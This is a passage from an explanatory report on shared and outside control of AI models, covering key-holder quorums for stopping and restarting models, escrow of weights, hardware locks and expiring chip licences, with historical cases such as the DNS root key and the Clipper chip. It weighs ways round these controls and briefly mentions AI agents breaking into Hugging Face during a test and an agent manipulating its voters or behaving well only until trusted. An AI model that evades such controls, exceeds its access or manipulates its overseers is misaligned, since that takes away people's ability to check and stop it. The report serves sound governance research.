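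All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. If there is also a 5% chance that one government compels all five to sign, the chance of wrongful use under the 3-of-5 rule rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%, nearly seven times the earlier figure. Requiring all five signatures would lower it only to 5%. A 4-of-7 rule would lower it only to about 5.3% if the same government could also compel the two added holders. But if the holders lived in different countries and the government could compel just two of the original five, the chance under the 3-of-5 rule would be about 2.2%.

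The probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the comparison still shows that independence matters more than the number of holders. The same is true of availability, since five reliable holders are little use if they are all unreachable at once, for example because they are on the same flight.

### Easier to stop than to restart

Where a dangerous model would do more harm than an outage, stopping it should need few key holders' signatures and restarting it should need many. Requiring few signatures for a stop makes it more likely that hospitals lose their software needlessly, but less likely that a dangerous model keeps running. Requiring many for a restart may prolong the outage, but it makes a wrongly approved restart less likely to bring the danger back.

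Suppose any two of the five holders can stop a model and four have to approve a restart. According to the table, there would then be a 0.05% chance that absences prevent a justified stop, and the same chance that corrupt holders can force a restart. The drawback is an 8.1% chance that corrupt holders can stop the model needlessly, and the same chance that absences delay a justified restart.

The number of holders needed to stop the model and the number needed to restart it must also add up to more than the total number of holders. If two of five holders could stop the model and three could restart it, the two who disagreed with a restart could stop it again a minute later. Requiring four to restart it avoids this, since two plus four is more than five.

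An 8.1% chance of a needless outage is high for a hospital. Like the 48-hour stops suggested earlier, a stop by two holders could lapse unless a third confirmed it. Only a confirmed stop would need four signatures to lift.

The designers also have to decide what happens when nobody signs anything. The servers could keep running until they receive a signed stop order, or they could stop unless they receive fresh permission every day. If permission needed four signatures out of five, any two holders could stop the model by withholding theirs, but it would also stop if two happened to be away on the same day. At the rate in the table, these accidental shutdowns would happen about thirty times a year. A stop order is the better choice for hospitals, as long as the developer cannot block it from reaching the servers.

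### The internet's root key

A quorum has protected the domain name system since 2010. Computers rely on this system to turn names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Digital signatures protect its answers from forgery, and the chain of signatures begins with a single key for the *root zone*, the top level of the system. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for this key, and an affiliate looks after it.

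IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to activate the hardware that contains the root key. A separate key protects the backups, and recovering it takes five of seven shares. The higher quorum makes sense because someone with that key and a stolen backup might be able to rebuild the root key outside the guarded buildings. The officers and share holders must come from separate organisations, and none may be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Every year, the share holders must prove that they still have their shares.

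The officers meet with staff at a *key ceremony*, where they follow a script to sign the keys that will protect the root zone in the coming months. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff doing routine maintenance found that a safe would not open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) told users that service would not be interrupted. Earlier ceremonies had produced signatures in advance, and a complete replica of the site was available in Virginia if the repair took too long. A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). On 15 February, Kim Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and the ceremony would start at midnight UTC, just over three days late.

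A different quorum would not have prevented the delay, because all the officers depended on the same safe. The locksmith also showed that someone with a drill can get past a lock in two days. The outside officers are therefore better protection against secret misuse than against an owner or a government that breaks in openly. Both sites are in the United States, so one government could seize the hardware wherever the officers live.

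*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an option the US government considered in 2008, would have divided the root key among several operating organisations. A seizure at one of them would have yielded only a share of the key. But the organisations would have had to work together every time they signed, which would have given them more ways to miss a deadline.

Two months after the broken safe, the pandemic kept the officers at home. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* explains that four of them sent their safe deposit keys to staff, who acted as their surrogates. Staff then had more than the three keys the quorum required, so the outsiders had to trust the people they were meant to check. The alternative was worse, because without a ceremony or a last-resort procedure, computers that check the signatures might have stopped accepting answers from July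 2020, as Domain Incite reported. The April ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three, so that the officers would not have to travel again soon.

An AI quorum would need a better plan for such an emergency. Each holder could name a substitute from another independent organisation in advance, so that nobody has to hand a key to the developer's staff.

The root key's record is otherwise good. IANA (2026) announced its sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions. ICANN began using a new root key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027. It reported that the change went as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The replacement took longer than intended. ICANN had created a new key in 2023 but had to retire it because the hardware protecting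 it had reached the end of its support, according to Wessels and Arends's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026). A developer that splits a control among several holders will also have to maintain the equipment for as long as the control is in use.

These ceremonies are a good template for approving a release or a restart, which can usually wait, but a poor one for stopping anything, because IANA doesn't have to be able to arrange a ceremony on less than 30 days' notice. Holders of an AI control could sign a stop order in advance and leave it with someone who is always on duty, but that person could then stop the AI model on their own.

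### DigiNotar and the public logs

Before a browser shows a bank's website, it checks a *certificate*, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site is genuine. In 2011 browsers accepted certificates from hundreds of authorities, and any one of them could vouch for any site. This was in effect a 1-of-n rule, under which every extra holder adds risk. If 100 authorities each had an independent 1% chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 63%.

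That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. One of them was for Google's websites, and someone used it to intercept the connections of about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not warn the public. The false Google certificate came to light only in late August, after a browser warned a user in Iran about it. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and the company went bankrupt within a month.

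The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its own online services, so cutting the company off threatened those services. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request. The holders of an AI control would need to give similar notice to hospitals using a model before withdrawing it, unless the danger was too great to wait.

Google engineers responded to failures like this one with *Certificate Transparency*. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, which return signed receipts, and browsers such as Chrome reject a new certificate that lacks receipts from at least two logs. Each log links its entries mathematically, so its operator cannot quietly delete or change one. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. The logs make it much more likely that someone will notice a false certificate,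 which raises *p* in the inequality, but they do not stop an authority from issuing one.

AI developers could copy this by building servers that obey a stop or restart order only if it already appears in a public log. A government could then not secretly order a newspaper's model offline. But a failure to act leaves nothing to log, so the key holders would also have to record each warning when they received it. If a warning contained details that could help attackers, the holders could log a digital fingerprint of it immediately and publish the text once the developer had fixed the fault.

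### Two keys for a nuclear missile

The US Air Force does not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. In the launch centres for its Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This *two-person rule* protects against a single officer who is disturbed or has taken a bribe. It does not check the decision to launch, because the president can give that order alone and both officers must carry it out. A rule that two of a developer's engineers must approve a restart would likewise stop a rogue engineer but do little against the chief executive who employs them both.

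In a *dual key* system, the two keyholders answer to different superiors. Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles between 1959 and 1963. A British officer held the key that started a launch and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead, so either government could prevent an attack by withholding its key.

Both rules suit actions that are catastrophic when taken wrongly, which may include releasing a dangerous model. A dual key would be a bad rule for stopping a model, because the developer could veto every stop by refusing to use its key.

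### Splitting the model itself

The holders could each keep part of the model instead of a key to it. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes this arrangement with two parties, Alice and Bob. Neural networks process data in layers, and Alice holds the first layer while Bob holds the rest. To answer a request, Alice runs her layer and sends the resulting numbers to Bob, who completes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends corrections back to her. Neither can run the whole model alone, so either can stop it by switching off their own server. A fault on either side also stops it, which is a weakness for a hospital using the model.

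Alice might try to escape the arrangement by rebuilding Bob's part. To test how hard this would be, the researchers trained image-recognition and game-playing networks, erased one part of each, and measured how much retraining it took to restore the original performance. They assumed the attacker had all the training data or, for the game-playing networks, the game itself.

Fully restoring either image network took about 40% as much training as the original. The game-playing networks were harder to restore because, without the missing layer, they played too poorly to generate useful training experience. They were easier to restore if the attacker had saved experience from the original network. The size of the missing part made little difference. Versions of one image network with about a tenfold difference in parameter count were roughly equally hard to complete.

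At that rate, an attacker would pay $400 million to complete a model that cost $1 billion to train. That might deter a small company, but perhaps not a large one that badly wanted sole control. The attacker might also settle for a slightly worse model, which was often much cheaper to recover in the experiments. Martic and colleagues treat 40% as an upper limit on the difficulty, because they tried only a few methods and think much faster ones probably exist. Their networks were also tiny by today's standards, so the figure may not apply to a large language model.

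*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) finds relatively little earlier work on splitting models for shared control and calls for more demonstrations. One similar method, SplitNN, is mainly meant to keep training data private.

Computing on an encrypted model would give the holders stronger protection. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. Each holder could keep part of the decryption key, so nobody could read the model's answers without the holders. *Secure multiparty computation* splits the numbers among several parties' computers, so no party can learn them from its own part. An attacker would have to break the encryption or persuade the parties to collude, because retraining one missing layer would no longer be enough.

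The obstacle is cost. In 2018, homomorphic encryption made each multiplication more than 1,000 times as expensive, and multiparty computation made it more than 24 times as expensive. If those figures applied to a whole answer, one that normally costs a cent would cost more than $10 with homomorphic encryption and more than 24 cents with multiparty computation. The figures are old, but in 2024 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still called for proof that either method could support shared control of a model. It described a third method, which relies on secure hardware, as hypothetical.

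### Letting the people affected decide

A small group of key holders may not represent everyone who depends on an AI agent. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a mathematical model in which the people who depend on an agent decide, at regular intervals, whether it may run and how much computing power it gets.

Each person can stake a special currency on authorising the agent or on halting it. The model adds up the square roots of each side's stakes and squares the sum to get that side's score, which gives more weight to many small stakes than to one large one. In the researchers' example, five supporters stake 4 each, for a score of (5 × 2)² = 100, and one objector stakes 36, for a score of 36. The supporters win because there are more of them, even though their stakes add up to only 20.

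Starting the agent requires a larger lead than keeping it running, for the same reason that a restart should need more signatures than a stop. Suppose the agent needs a lead of 50 to start and 20 to continue. It starts with a lead of 64. In the next period, everyone repeats their stake and a second objector adds 9. The opposing total becomes (6 + 3)² = 81, the lead falls to 19, and the agent stops. A sixth supporter, also staking 4, would raise the lead to 63, which is enough to start the agent again.

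An agent that wins the vote receives a signed licence with a computing budget and an expiry date, which suitable chips could enforce. External safety tests cap the budget, however much support the agent has. The vote does not remove the need for trustworthy key holders, because someone must still keep the key that signs the licences. Chandra and colleagues suggest a quorum of representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent.

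It also needs a reliable way to tell people apart. If the objector with 36 posed as nine people staking 4 each, the opposing total would be (9 × 2)² = 324, and that one person could halt an agent that everyone else wanted. The researchers assume that some other system prevents this.

They limit their model to agents that affect a definable group in ways people can mostly reverse, such as one that allocates a city's electricity. They exclude weapons and general-purpose chatbots, and say a vote is inappropriate where the harm could be catastrophic. They also want a halt to be a pause for review, with due process, instead of an instant kill switch.

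The company running the agent posts a bond to compensate people the agent harms, but only people who staked something on halting the agent can receive it. A patient whose discharge letter left out an allergy would get nothing unless they had known about the agent and opposed it beforehand. Paying everyone with a verified injury would be fairer.

The researchers regard manipulation by the agent as the main unsolved problem. An agent could persuade the people who vote on it, or behave well only until it had earned their trust. The software that drafts discharge letters might win the support of busy doctors by being pleasant and quick, if they never saw the letters that went wrong. Basing compensation on outcomes instead of opinions would help, but someone would have to verify the outcomes.

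### Holders, evidence and copies

Cryptography can enforce the number of signatures required, but someone still has to choose the signers. If a developer appoints all five holders, they may be no more independent than its own managers. A better rule would bar any single body from appointing enough holders to stop or restart the model. With a stop quorum of two, each holder would need a separate appointer, such as the developer, a regulator, a hospital association, a university and a patients' organisation. The patients' holder could not stop the model alone but would need only one ally. This comes closer than most arrangements to the veto that England's lenders gained through Parliament.

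Holders also need to know what they are approving. If someone has tampered with a holder's computer, the screen may show an order to stop one model while the holder signs an order to release another. A separate device that shows the order before the holder signs it reduces this risk. Bad evidence is harder to guard against. If all five holders rely on the same summary from the developer, a misleading summary can fool them all, much as one government could compel them all. They should receive the outside evaluators' findings directly, along with reports from the pharmacists who compare letters with charts. They also need enough time and technical help to question both.

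A quorum controls only the computers that check for it. The developer may have a backup that runs without any signature, a hospital may have an installed copy, and a thief may have the weights. If IANA staff lose track of a copy of a new root key on its way to a secure site, they must treat the key as compromised and never put it into use. ICANN can follow that rule because it can create another key, but a developer that loses track of a copy of its weights cannot make the copy harmless by training a new model. The holders can demand a list of all copies before they accept the job, and an auditor can check the list, but both may miss a copy that the developer has hidden.

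## Escrow with a neutral third party

A quorum of key holders would want as few copies of a model as possible, but a hospital that depends on the model may want an extra copy held elsewhere. If the developer goes out of business, that copy could be the only way to keep the service running. In *escrow*, a neutral agent holds the copy and releases it to the customer only under conditions that the parties agreed on beforehand.

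The deposit can also be a decryption key that a developer needs to release a model, or money that the developer loses if it breaks a promise.

### How software escrow works

Companies have used escrow for ordinary software for decades. A customer usually receives a program in a form that computers can run but people can't easily read or change. SCL's *Investing in business continuity* explains that programmers need the source code to correct errors or connect the program to other systems. The supplier wants to keep the code secret because much of the product's value lies in it.

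Suppose the twelve hospitals ask for an escrow agreement covering the program that drafts their discharge letters. It would normally work like this:

1. The software company deposits the source code with an agent, along with the documentation and tools another programmer would need. It has to deposit new versions at set intervals.
2. The agent checks the deposit. A basic check confirms only that the files open. In a thorough one, the agent builds the program from the code and compares it with the version the hospitals use.
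3. The contract lists the events that allow a release, such as the company's bankruptcy or its refusal to maintain the program.
4. If the hospitals claim that one of these events has happened, the agent tells the company, which has a short time to object. An arbitrator or a court settles any dispute.
5. The hospitals receive the code, usually with permission to repair and maintain the program but not to sell it.

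The agent might also fail by losing the files, closing down or refusing a justified release. A careful contract names a successor and requires a second storage site. *Source Code Escrow* (Mezrich, 2001) also criticizes how agents handle confidentiality and limit their own liability. An agent whose liability is capped at a year's fees has little to lose by being careless with a hospital's only backup. Even with a good agent, bankruptcy law may let the supplier's creditors claim the deposit before the hospitals get it.

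Mezrich doubts that customers need source code escrow at all, partly because code is rarely released from escrow and software doesn't stay in use for long. The rarity of releases is a weak objection, since insurance is worth having even though most insured houses never burn down. Software's short life is a more serious problem for AI, where a deposit can be out of date within weeks.

An escrow agreement can favour the beneficiaries by giving them more say over a release. The company behind Qt, a widely used set of tools for building programs, has an escrow agreement with a foundation. The foundation's board includes representatives of the company and of KDE, a volunteer community that relies on Qt, and KDE's representatives have the deciding vote in a tie. If the company stops publishing free versions of Qt, the foundation can release the code for anyone to use. Hospitals could ask for a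 similar vote, although they might be less neutral when their own software is down.

### Why a model is harder to deposit

A copy of an AI model is easy to steal but expensive to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running it requires loading all of it into the memory of AI chips, and if each chip holds 80 gigabytes, one working copy needs at least 25 chips. A hospital's IT department could therefore store the deposited copy without being able to run it.

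An escrowed copy of a model's weights would be a target for attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the weights of a fully trained model are likely to be the most immediate target, and notes that many people at a developer already have access to them. It recommends giving access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they need it. An escrow agent would be one more organisation with a copy, probably for years, and it might spend less on security than the developer does.

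The agent could reduce this risk by encrypting the weights and leaving the key with somebody else, or dividing it among several holders. When a release became due, the agent could send the model to one standby operator instead of to twelve hospitals. The hospitals would then use the model over the internet as before. If a chip cost $3 an hour, keeping 25 ready for a year would cost about $657,000, and the twelve hospitals would probably need more than one working copy.

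Frequent updates make it harder to keep the deposit current. According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), organisations piloting AI models in 2024 often updated them weekly or monthly. A deposit made every three months could therefore be a dozen versions behind. An older version might help the hospitals if the latest update had introduced the allergy fault, but they would need to test it with their current software before relying on it.

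The agent would also have trouble telling whether the deposit was genuine. A *digital fingerprint*, a short code calculated from a file, can prove that nobody has altered the deposit since it arrived, but not that it is the same model the developer is selling. To check that, the agent would have to run the deposited model, send the same few thousand prompts to it and to the public service, and compare the answers. Even identical models give slightly different answers, so a close match would be strong evidence but not proof. The deposit also has to include the filters and other software around the model. Without the filter that Anthropic added in June, for example, a released copy of Fable might have helped attackers in the way the government feared.

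Some escrow companies advertise services for AI models, but no leading developer is publicly known to have placed its best model's weights in escrow for its customers.

### A release that undoes a shutdown

A contract that releases the model from escrow whenever the service stops would defeat a safety shutdown. If the developer withdrew its model because criminals were using it to attack power grids, the hospitals' agent would have to put the same model back into operation.

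So the release condition should apply when a supplier has failed or abandoned its product, but not when the developer or a government has stopped the model for safety reasons. A developer could abuse this exclusion by dropping an unprofitable model and claiming it was dangerous, to keep the deposit from the hospitals. To prevent this, the contract could require an outside evaluator to check the claim within a week, and require the model to be released if the evaluator found no real evidence of danger.

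Escrow would have helped little during the June export order. An American agent would have had to obey the same restriction on foreigners as Anthropic, so the hospital in Toronto would have needed an agent outside the United States that already held a copy.

### Locking a model until someone approves it

Escrow can also delay a release until somebody outside the developer agrees to it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call this *model locking* and include it in their plan for a "Pause Button" that could halt the training of very powerful AI. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt.

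Under one proposal, AI chips would encrypt a model's weights during training. The developer's researchers could train and test the model, but it wouldn't run outside approved machines without a decryption key. A national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators would hold the key and decide whether to release it. Governments would have to require these chips for large or risky training runs, and auditors would visit developers to check that they were using them.

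Al Ramiah and colleagues took the idea from *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which describes how the hardware might work. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small *secure processor* that would control everything that goes in or out. If someone broke the seal, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip. The processor would let a powerful model's weights leave only in a form that other chips of the same type could decrypt. It could also refuse to run a large model without a digital receipt showing that the model had passed certain tests.

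The two papers differ over what the outside party does. Petrie and colleagues would let the processor hold back the weights until another party signed a confirmation that it had received some information, such as test results, even if it disliked them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require the party's approval, which gives it the power to block a release. A regulator could abuse that power by keeping a good model locked to protect a favoured rival. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to decrypt the model together, which would make such abuse harder.

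Automated tests could replace part of this judgement. Petrie and colleagues describe a test in which the evaluator never sees the weights, the developer never sees the questions, and only the result is disclosed. For the hospitals, such a test could give the model 1,000 invented patient records and count how many of its letters left out an allergy. It would miss doubled doses if nobody had thought to test for them.

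Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that model locking does nothing about misuse by the developer itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and OpenAI could still have run that test with a locked model. Petrie and colleagues describe a way around their own rules. Some AI systems consist of several networks that hardly communicate, and a chip running one of them may not detect that it is part of a larger system. A developer might use this to keep each network below the size at which a test is compulsory, though the system would probably perform somewhat worse.

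This form of model locking doesn't exist yet. In 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues estimated that the remaining research would take one to five years. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work but unsure how well it would resist attack. An early prototype, built from ordinary parts for under $5,000 a unit, was not meant to meet all their security requirements.

Researchers have built a simpler kind of lock to protect developers from thieves. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* describes models that do little better than random guessing without the right key. *LLA* (2025) puts a lock in the AI chip, so that an activated chip serves as a licence from the model's owner. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) finds such preventive measures much less developed than methods for proving who owns a model. In all this work the owner keeps the key. A regulator would need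 to hold it instead, and be sure that the developer had kept no unlocked copy.

### Money a developer can lose

If the developer in the earlier example also placed $200 million in escrow, being caught would cost it $550 million instead of $350 million. With a 0.2 chance of being caught, its expected loss would be $110 million. That is more than the $100 million it would gain by ignoring the fault, so it would do better to keep its promise.

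The deposit is most useful when the company is in trouble. If the same developer were close to bankruptcy, a $200 million deposit would raise what it had to lose from $90 million to $290 million, enough to deter it if the chance of discovery was above about 0.34. The money is already out of the company's hands, so unlike a fine, it doesn't have to be collected from a firm that can't pay. If the developer borrows the $200 million at 5% a year and the account earns 4%, the deposit costs it $2 million a year.

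Neither the agent nor the official who declares a breach should receive the money, because that would give them a reason to find one. The money could compensate patients and hospitals for losses they can prove, and any remainder could go to a fund for outside evaluators.

A deposit from the developer can also discourage wrongful use. If the developer shuts off the hospitals' software without notice, they might receive a fixed sum from the deposit for every hour the software stays off. But the risk of losing this money would also make the developer slower to stop a dangerous model. The developer should therefore get the money back if an evaluator later agrees that the evidence justified a stop, even if the alarm turned out to be false.

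Forfeitable deposits are common outside AI. Mining companies, for instance, often have to post bonds that pay for cleaning up a site if they abandon it. Deposits to back AI safety promises are still mostly proposals, such as the bond that Chandra and colleagues would require from a company running an AI agent.

| Use of escrow | Deposit | Released when | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping software running | Source code | The supplier fails or stops maintaining it | In ordinary commercial use |
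| Keeping a model running | Weights, filters and supporting software | The supplier fails, but not after a safety stop | Advertised, with no known deposit of a leading model |
| Approving a release | Decryption key | A regulator or other third party approves | Proposed |
| Backing a safety promise | Money | The developer breaks the promise | Common in other industries, proposed for AI |

### The Clipper chip

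In April 1993 the US government announced an encryption chip for telephones, later known as Clipper. It was meant to protect callers from eavesdroppers while letting the police listen with legal permission. Using it was voluntary.

Each chip had its own permanent secret key. The government split that key into two parts, each useless alone, and gave them to two escrow agents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. Whenever two people made an encrypted call, each chip also sent a short *access field* containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. An investigator with a lawful wiretap could read the serial number, ask both agents for their parts, rebuild the chip's key and decrypt the call.

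Denning and Smid describe elaborate safeguards in *Key Escrowing Today*. A request for keys had to identify the legal authority for the wiretap and its duration, and a government lawyer had to confirm it. Two officers from each agent then carried the disks to the police. The police had to erase the chip's key when the surveillance ended, and the Justice Department would audit every release. Each agent kept spare copies at a second site in case of fire or sabotage. By September 1994 the agents had not released any keys for a real investigation.

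Smid managed the programme and Denning had reviewed it as an outside expert, so they knew it well but were hardly neutral. They described the safeguards but did not assess how well the safeguards worked.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could send a false access field that the other person's chip would accept but investigators couldn't use. The user could then keep the government's strong encryption while avoiding the escrow. Denning and Smid estimated that finding a false field that worked took about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for a phone call but not for an email.

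NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said that the designers had known users could defeat the feature with enough time and trouble. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid the police would do something simpler, such as using another device or encrypting the message twice. That was true, but it weakened the case for the scheme, because if serious criminals could avoid escrow so easily, the agents would mostly hold the keys of people the police had no reason to investigate.

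AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip. It was a phone device that cost over $1,000, and the government promised to buy many of them. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw he found. The agents would have had to guard a growing database of keys that any eavesdropper would want, and the chip added expensive hardware just as software was making encryption almost free.

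The government tried several other versions before giving up by the end of the decade. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), written by eleven security researchers including Blaze, covered the risks and costs of all such schemes for giving governments access to encrypted messages, not just Clipper. A passage from the 1998 revision, quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, warns of technical attacks, mistakes and corruption, and says that costly encryption would leave vulnerable networks unprotected for longer. It says supporters of key escrow must show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

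The argument returned when police again asked for guaranteed access to data. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) added a governance problem to the technical ones. If such access existed worldwide, somebody would have to decide which countries could use it and make them respect human rights. Escrow also conflicts with modern encryption, which often discards each key after use so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages, whereas an escrow agent has to keep the key or some other way in.

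The police had a real need, but losing the argument doesn't seem to have hurt their investigations much in the following decade. Blaze cites the federal wiretap report for 2010, in which investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Encryption has spread a great deal since then.

### A uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, owns a reserve of uranium for countries whose supply has been cut off. The reserve is meant to make countries less afraid of relying on foreign fuel, so that fewer build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs.

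The bank is at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. The IAEA bought the uranium from a French company and from Kazakhstan's state uranium company, and both deliveries arrived in late 2019. Donors gave about $150 million for the purchase and at least 20 years of operation. The donors included the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity whose $50 million pledge started the project.

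The IAEA's Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit, approved the bank in 2010 and set the conditions for using it. A member country must meet all of them:

- Exceptional circumstances have interrupted the fuel supply to its power plant, and it can't buy uranium on the market or from another government.
- The IAEA's latest inspection report found no sign that it had diverted nuclear material, and the Board isn't considering any problem with its inspections.
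- It has an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection.

The IAEA's director general applies these conditions to each request. The requesting country pays the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to refill the bank. Kazakhstan guards the site but doesn't own the uranium or decide who gets it. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA signed transit agreements with Russia and China.

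No country drew on the bank in its first five years. This may mean that the market worked, or that the bank's existence discouraged suppliers from cutting anyone off for political reasons. Without a withdrawal, it is unclear how quickly the IAEA could deliver in a crisis, or whether Russia or China would let a shipment through to a country they were quarrelling with. The uranium also needs further processing before it can go into a reactor, so a country that had lost its fuel manufacturer as well could not use it. Similarly, a hospital that received a model's weights could not use them without chips to run them on.

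### Why one deposit was the more dangerous target

The escrow agents might never have noticed if someone had copied Clipper's keys, because the originals would have stayed in place. With both parts of the keys and some other secrets from the system, the thief could have listened to any Clipper call, live or recorded. The store of keys would also have become a more valuable target with every phone sold. To steal from the uranium bank, a thief would have to move steel cylinders weighing more than two tonnes each past guards, and inspectors would find them missing. The thief would then need an enrichment plant to make a weapon.

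The two deposits also served different people. A country that asks for uranium benefits directly, whereas Clipper's escrow feature helped only the police. The chip's intended buyers were still expected to pay for it, and most of them bought other products.

The comparison has limits. Experts predicted the danger, but no theft of Clipper's keys is known, and the scheme failed because hardly anyone wanted the product. The bank has never faced a real request. But the physical difference between something a thief can copy and something a thief must carry away doesn't depend on what happened in either case.

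Model weights are more like Clipper's keys, since a thief can copy them without removing anything. They are arguably riskier to deposit, because a stolen model has many uses, while Clipper's keys only gave access to calls. A decryption key for a locked model is safer to deposit, since a thief would also need the encrypted weights and, in the design by Petrie and colleagues, suitable chips. Money is the safest of the three, because a theft shows up in the account and an insurer can replace what was lost.

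Money would not replace the AI that a hospital uses to draft discharge letters, however. Hospitals that need continuity could borrow another feature of the uranium bank, which stores a standard product that many reactors can use once a manufacturer has processed it, rather than each country's usual fuel from its usual supplier. A similar reserve for AI would consist of chips, staff and a public model that the hospitals had already tested with their software. A public model somewhat behind the best private ones is probably good enough for sorting scans during an emergency. Nobody would have to deposit a secret model, and the only weights a thief could steal would be ones that anyone can download.

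## Chips and cloud providers that enforce rules

A thief who copies a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and chips are much harder to copy. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make the advanced chips that leading models need, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If those factories built a rule into every chip, the rule would apply even to copies that no developer can switch off, such as a model installed at a hospital or one anyone can download.

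A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a feature built into or around a chip that reports on or limits how people use it. If the mechanism only reports, whoever reads the reports decides how to respond, while a mechanism that can disable the chip gives power to whoever can trigger it. Cloud companies can already do some of this monitoring and limiting without new hardware, because they own the chips their customers rent.

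### Chips that report on themselves

An *attestation* is a signed report from a chip or computer describing its hardware and the software it is running. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its *firmware*, the low-level program that controls it. Someone who wants a report sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with a description of what it is running. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't pass off an old report as a new one.

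The twelve hospitals could request such a report from the servers that draft their discharge letters. The report could show whether the developer had loaded the corrected model, which the hospitals otherwise have to take on trust, but it could not show that the letters now list every allergy.

Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using attestation to create records of how developers train models. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that such records don't stop a developer from using other software that leaves no record. When they wrote, Nvidia's version of attestation also covered only a single server, while developers train leading models on thousands of chips. Nvidia designed it to protect cloud customers from one another, so it offers little protection against an owner who opens up the chip.

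Attestation can also help establish where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a request and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer unless somebody extracts its key. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

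### Licences that run out

With *offline licensing*, a chip works only while it holds a valid signed licence. The licence sets how long the chip may run or how many calculations it may perform. The chip checks the signature, counts down the allowance, and slows or stops when the allowance runs out. In one design that Ansari describes, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. The owner can deliver the next licence on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection.

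The licence has to expire because the chip's owner controls everything that reaches the chip and could block an order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to build a remote off switch. Whoever signs the licences is therefore the custodian, even if someone else owns the chips.

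The hospitals could have bought an installed copy so that no developer could cut them off by mistake. With licensed chips, they would depend on the signer instead, and a lost key or forgotten deadline would shut them down by accident. A signer who renewed every licence without checking would also be failing to act.

Licence length determines which of these failures is more likely. If licences last 90 days and renewals are spread evenly, a chip will keep working for an average of 45 days after the signer decides to stop it. An hourly licence would stop it much sooner, but a two-hour fault at the signer's office would also stop every hospital's chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through a *data diode*, a link that lets data in but not out, so that secure sites need not worry about leaks. This makes short licences more convenient but doesn't help if the signer is unavailable.

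Another weakness of a licence that counts calculations is that an owner could save up allowances by leaving chips idle for months, then use them all after the signer has refused to renew.

Licences could also be required only for certain activities, such as very large training runs. Petrie and colleagues describe a *baseline ruleset* that a chip falls back on when its licence expires. It might always permit small groups of chips to work, or always permit a particular model that regulators consider safe. A hospital could then keep sorting scans whatever the signer did. But if regulators had permanently approved the discharge-letter model before anyone found the allergy fault, they could not use the chips to withdraw it.

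### Rules inside the enclosure

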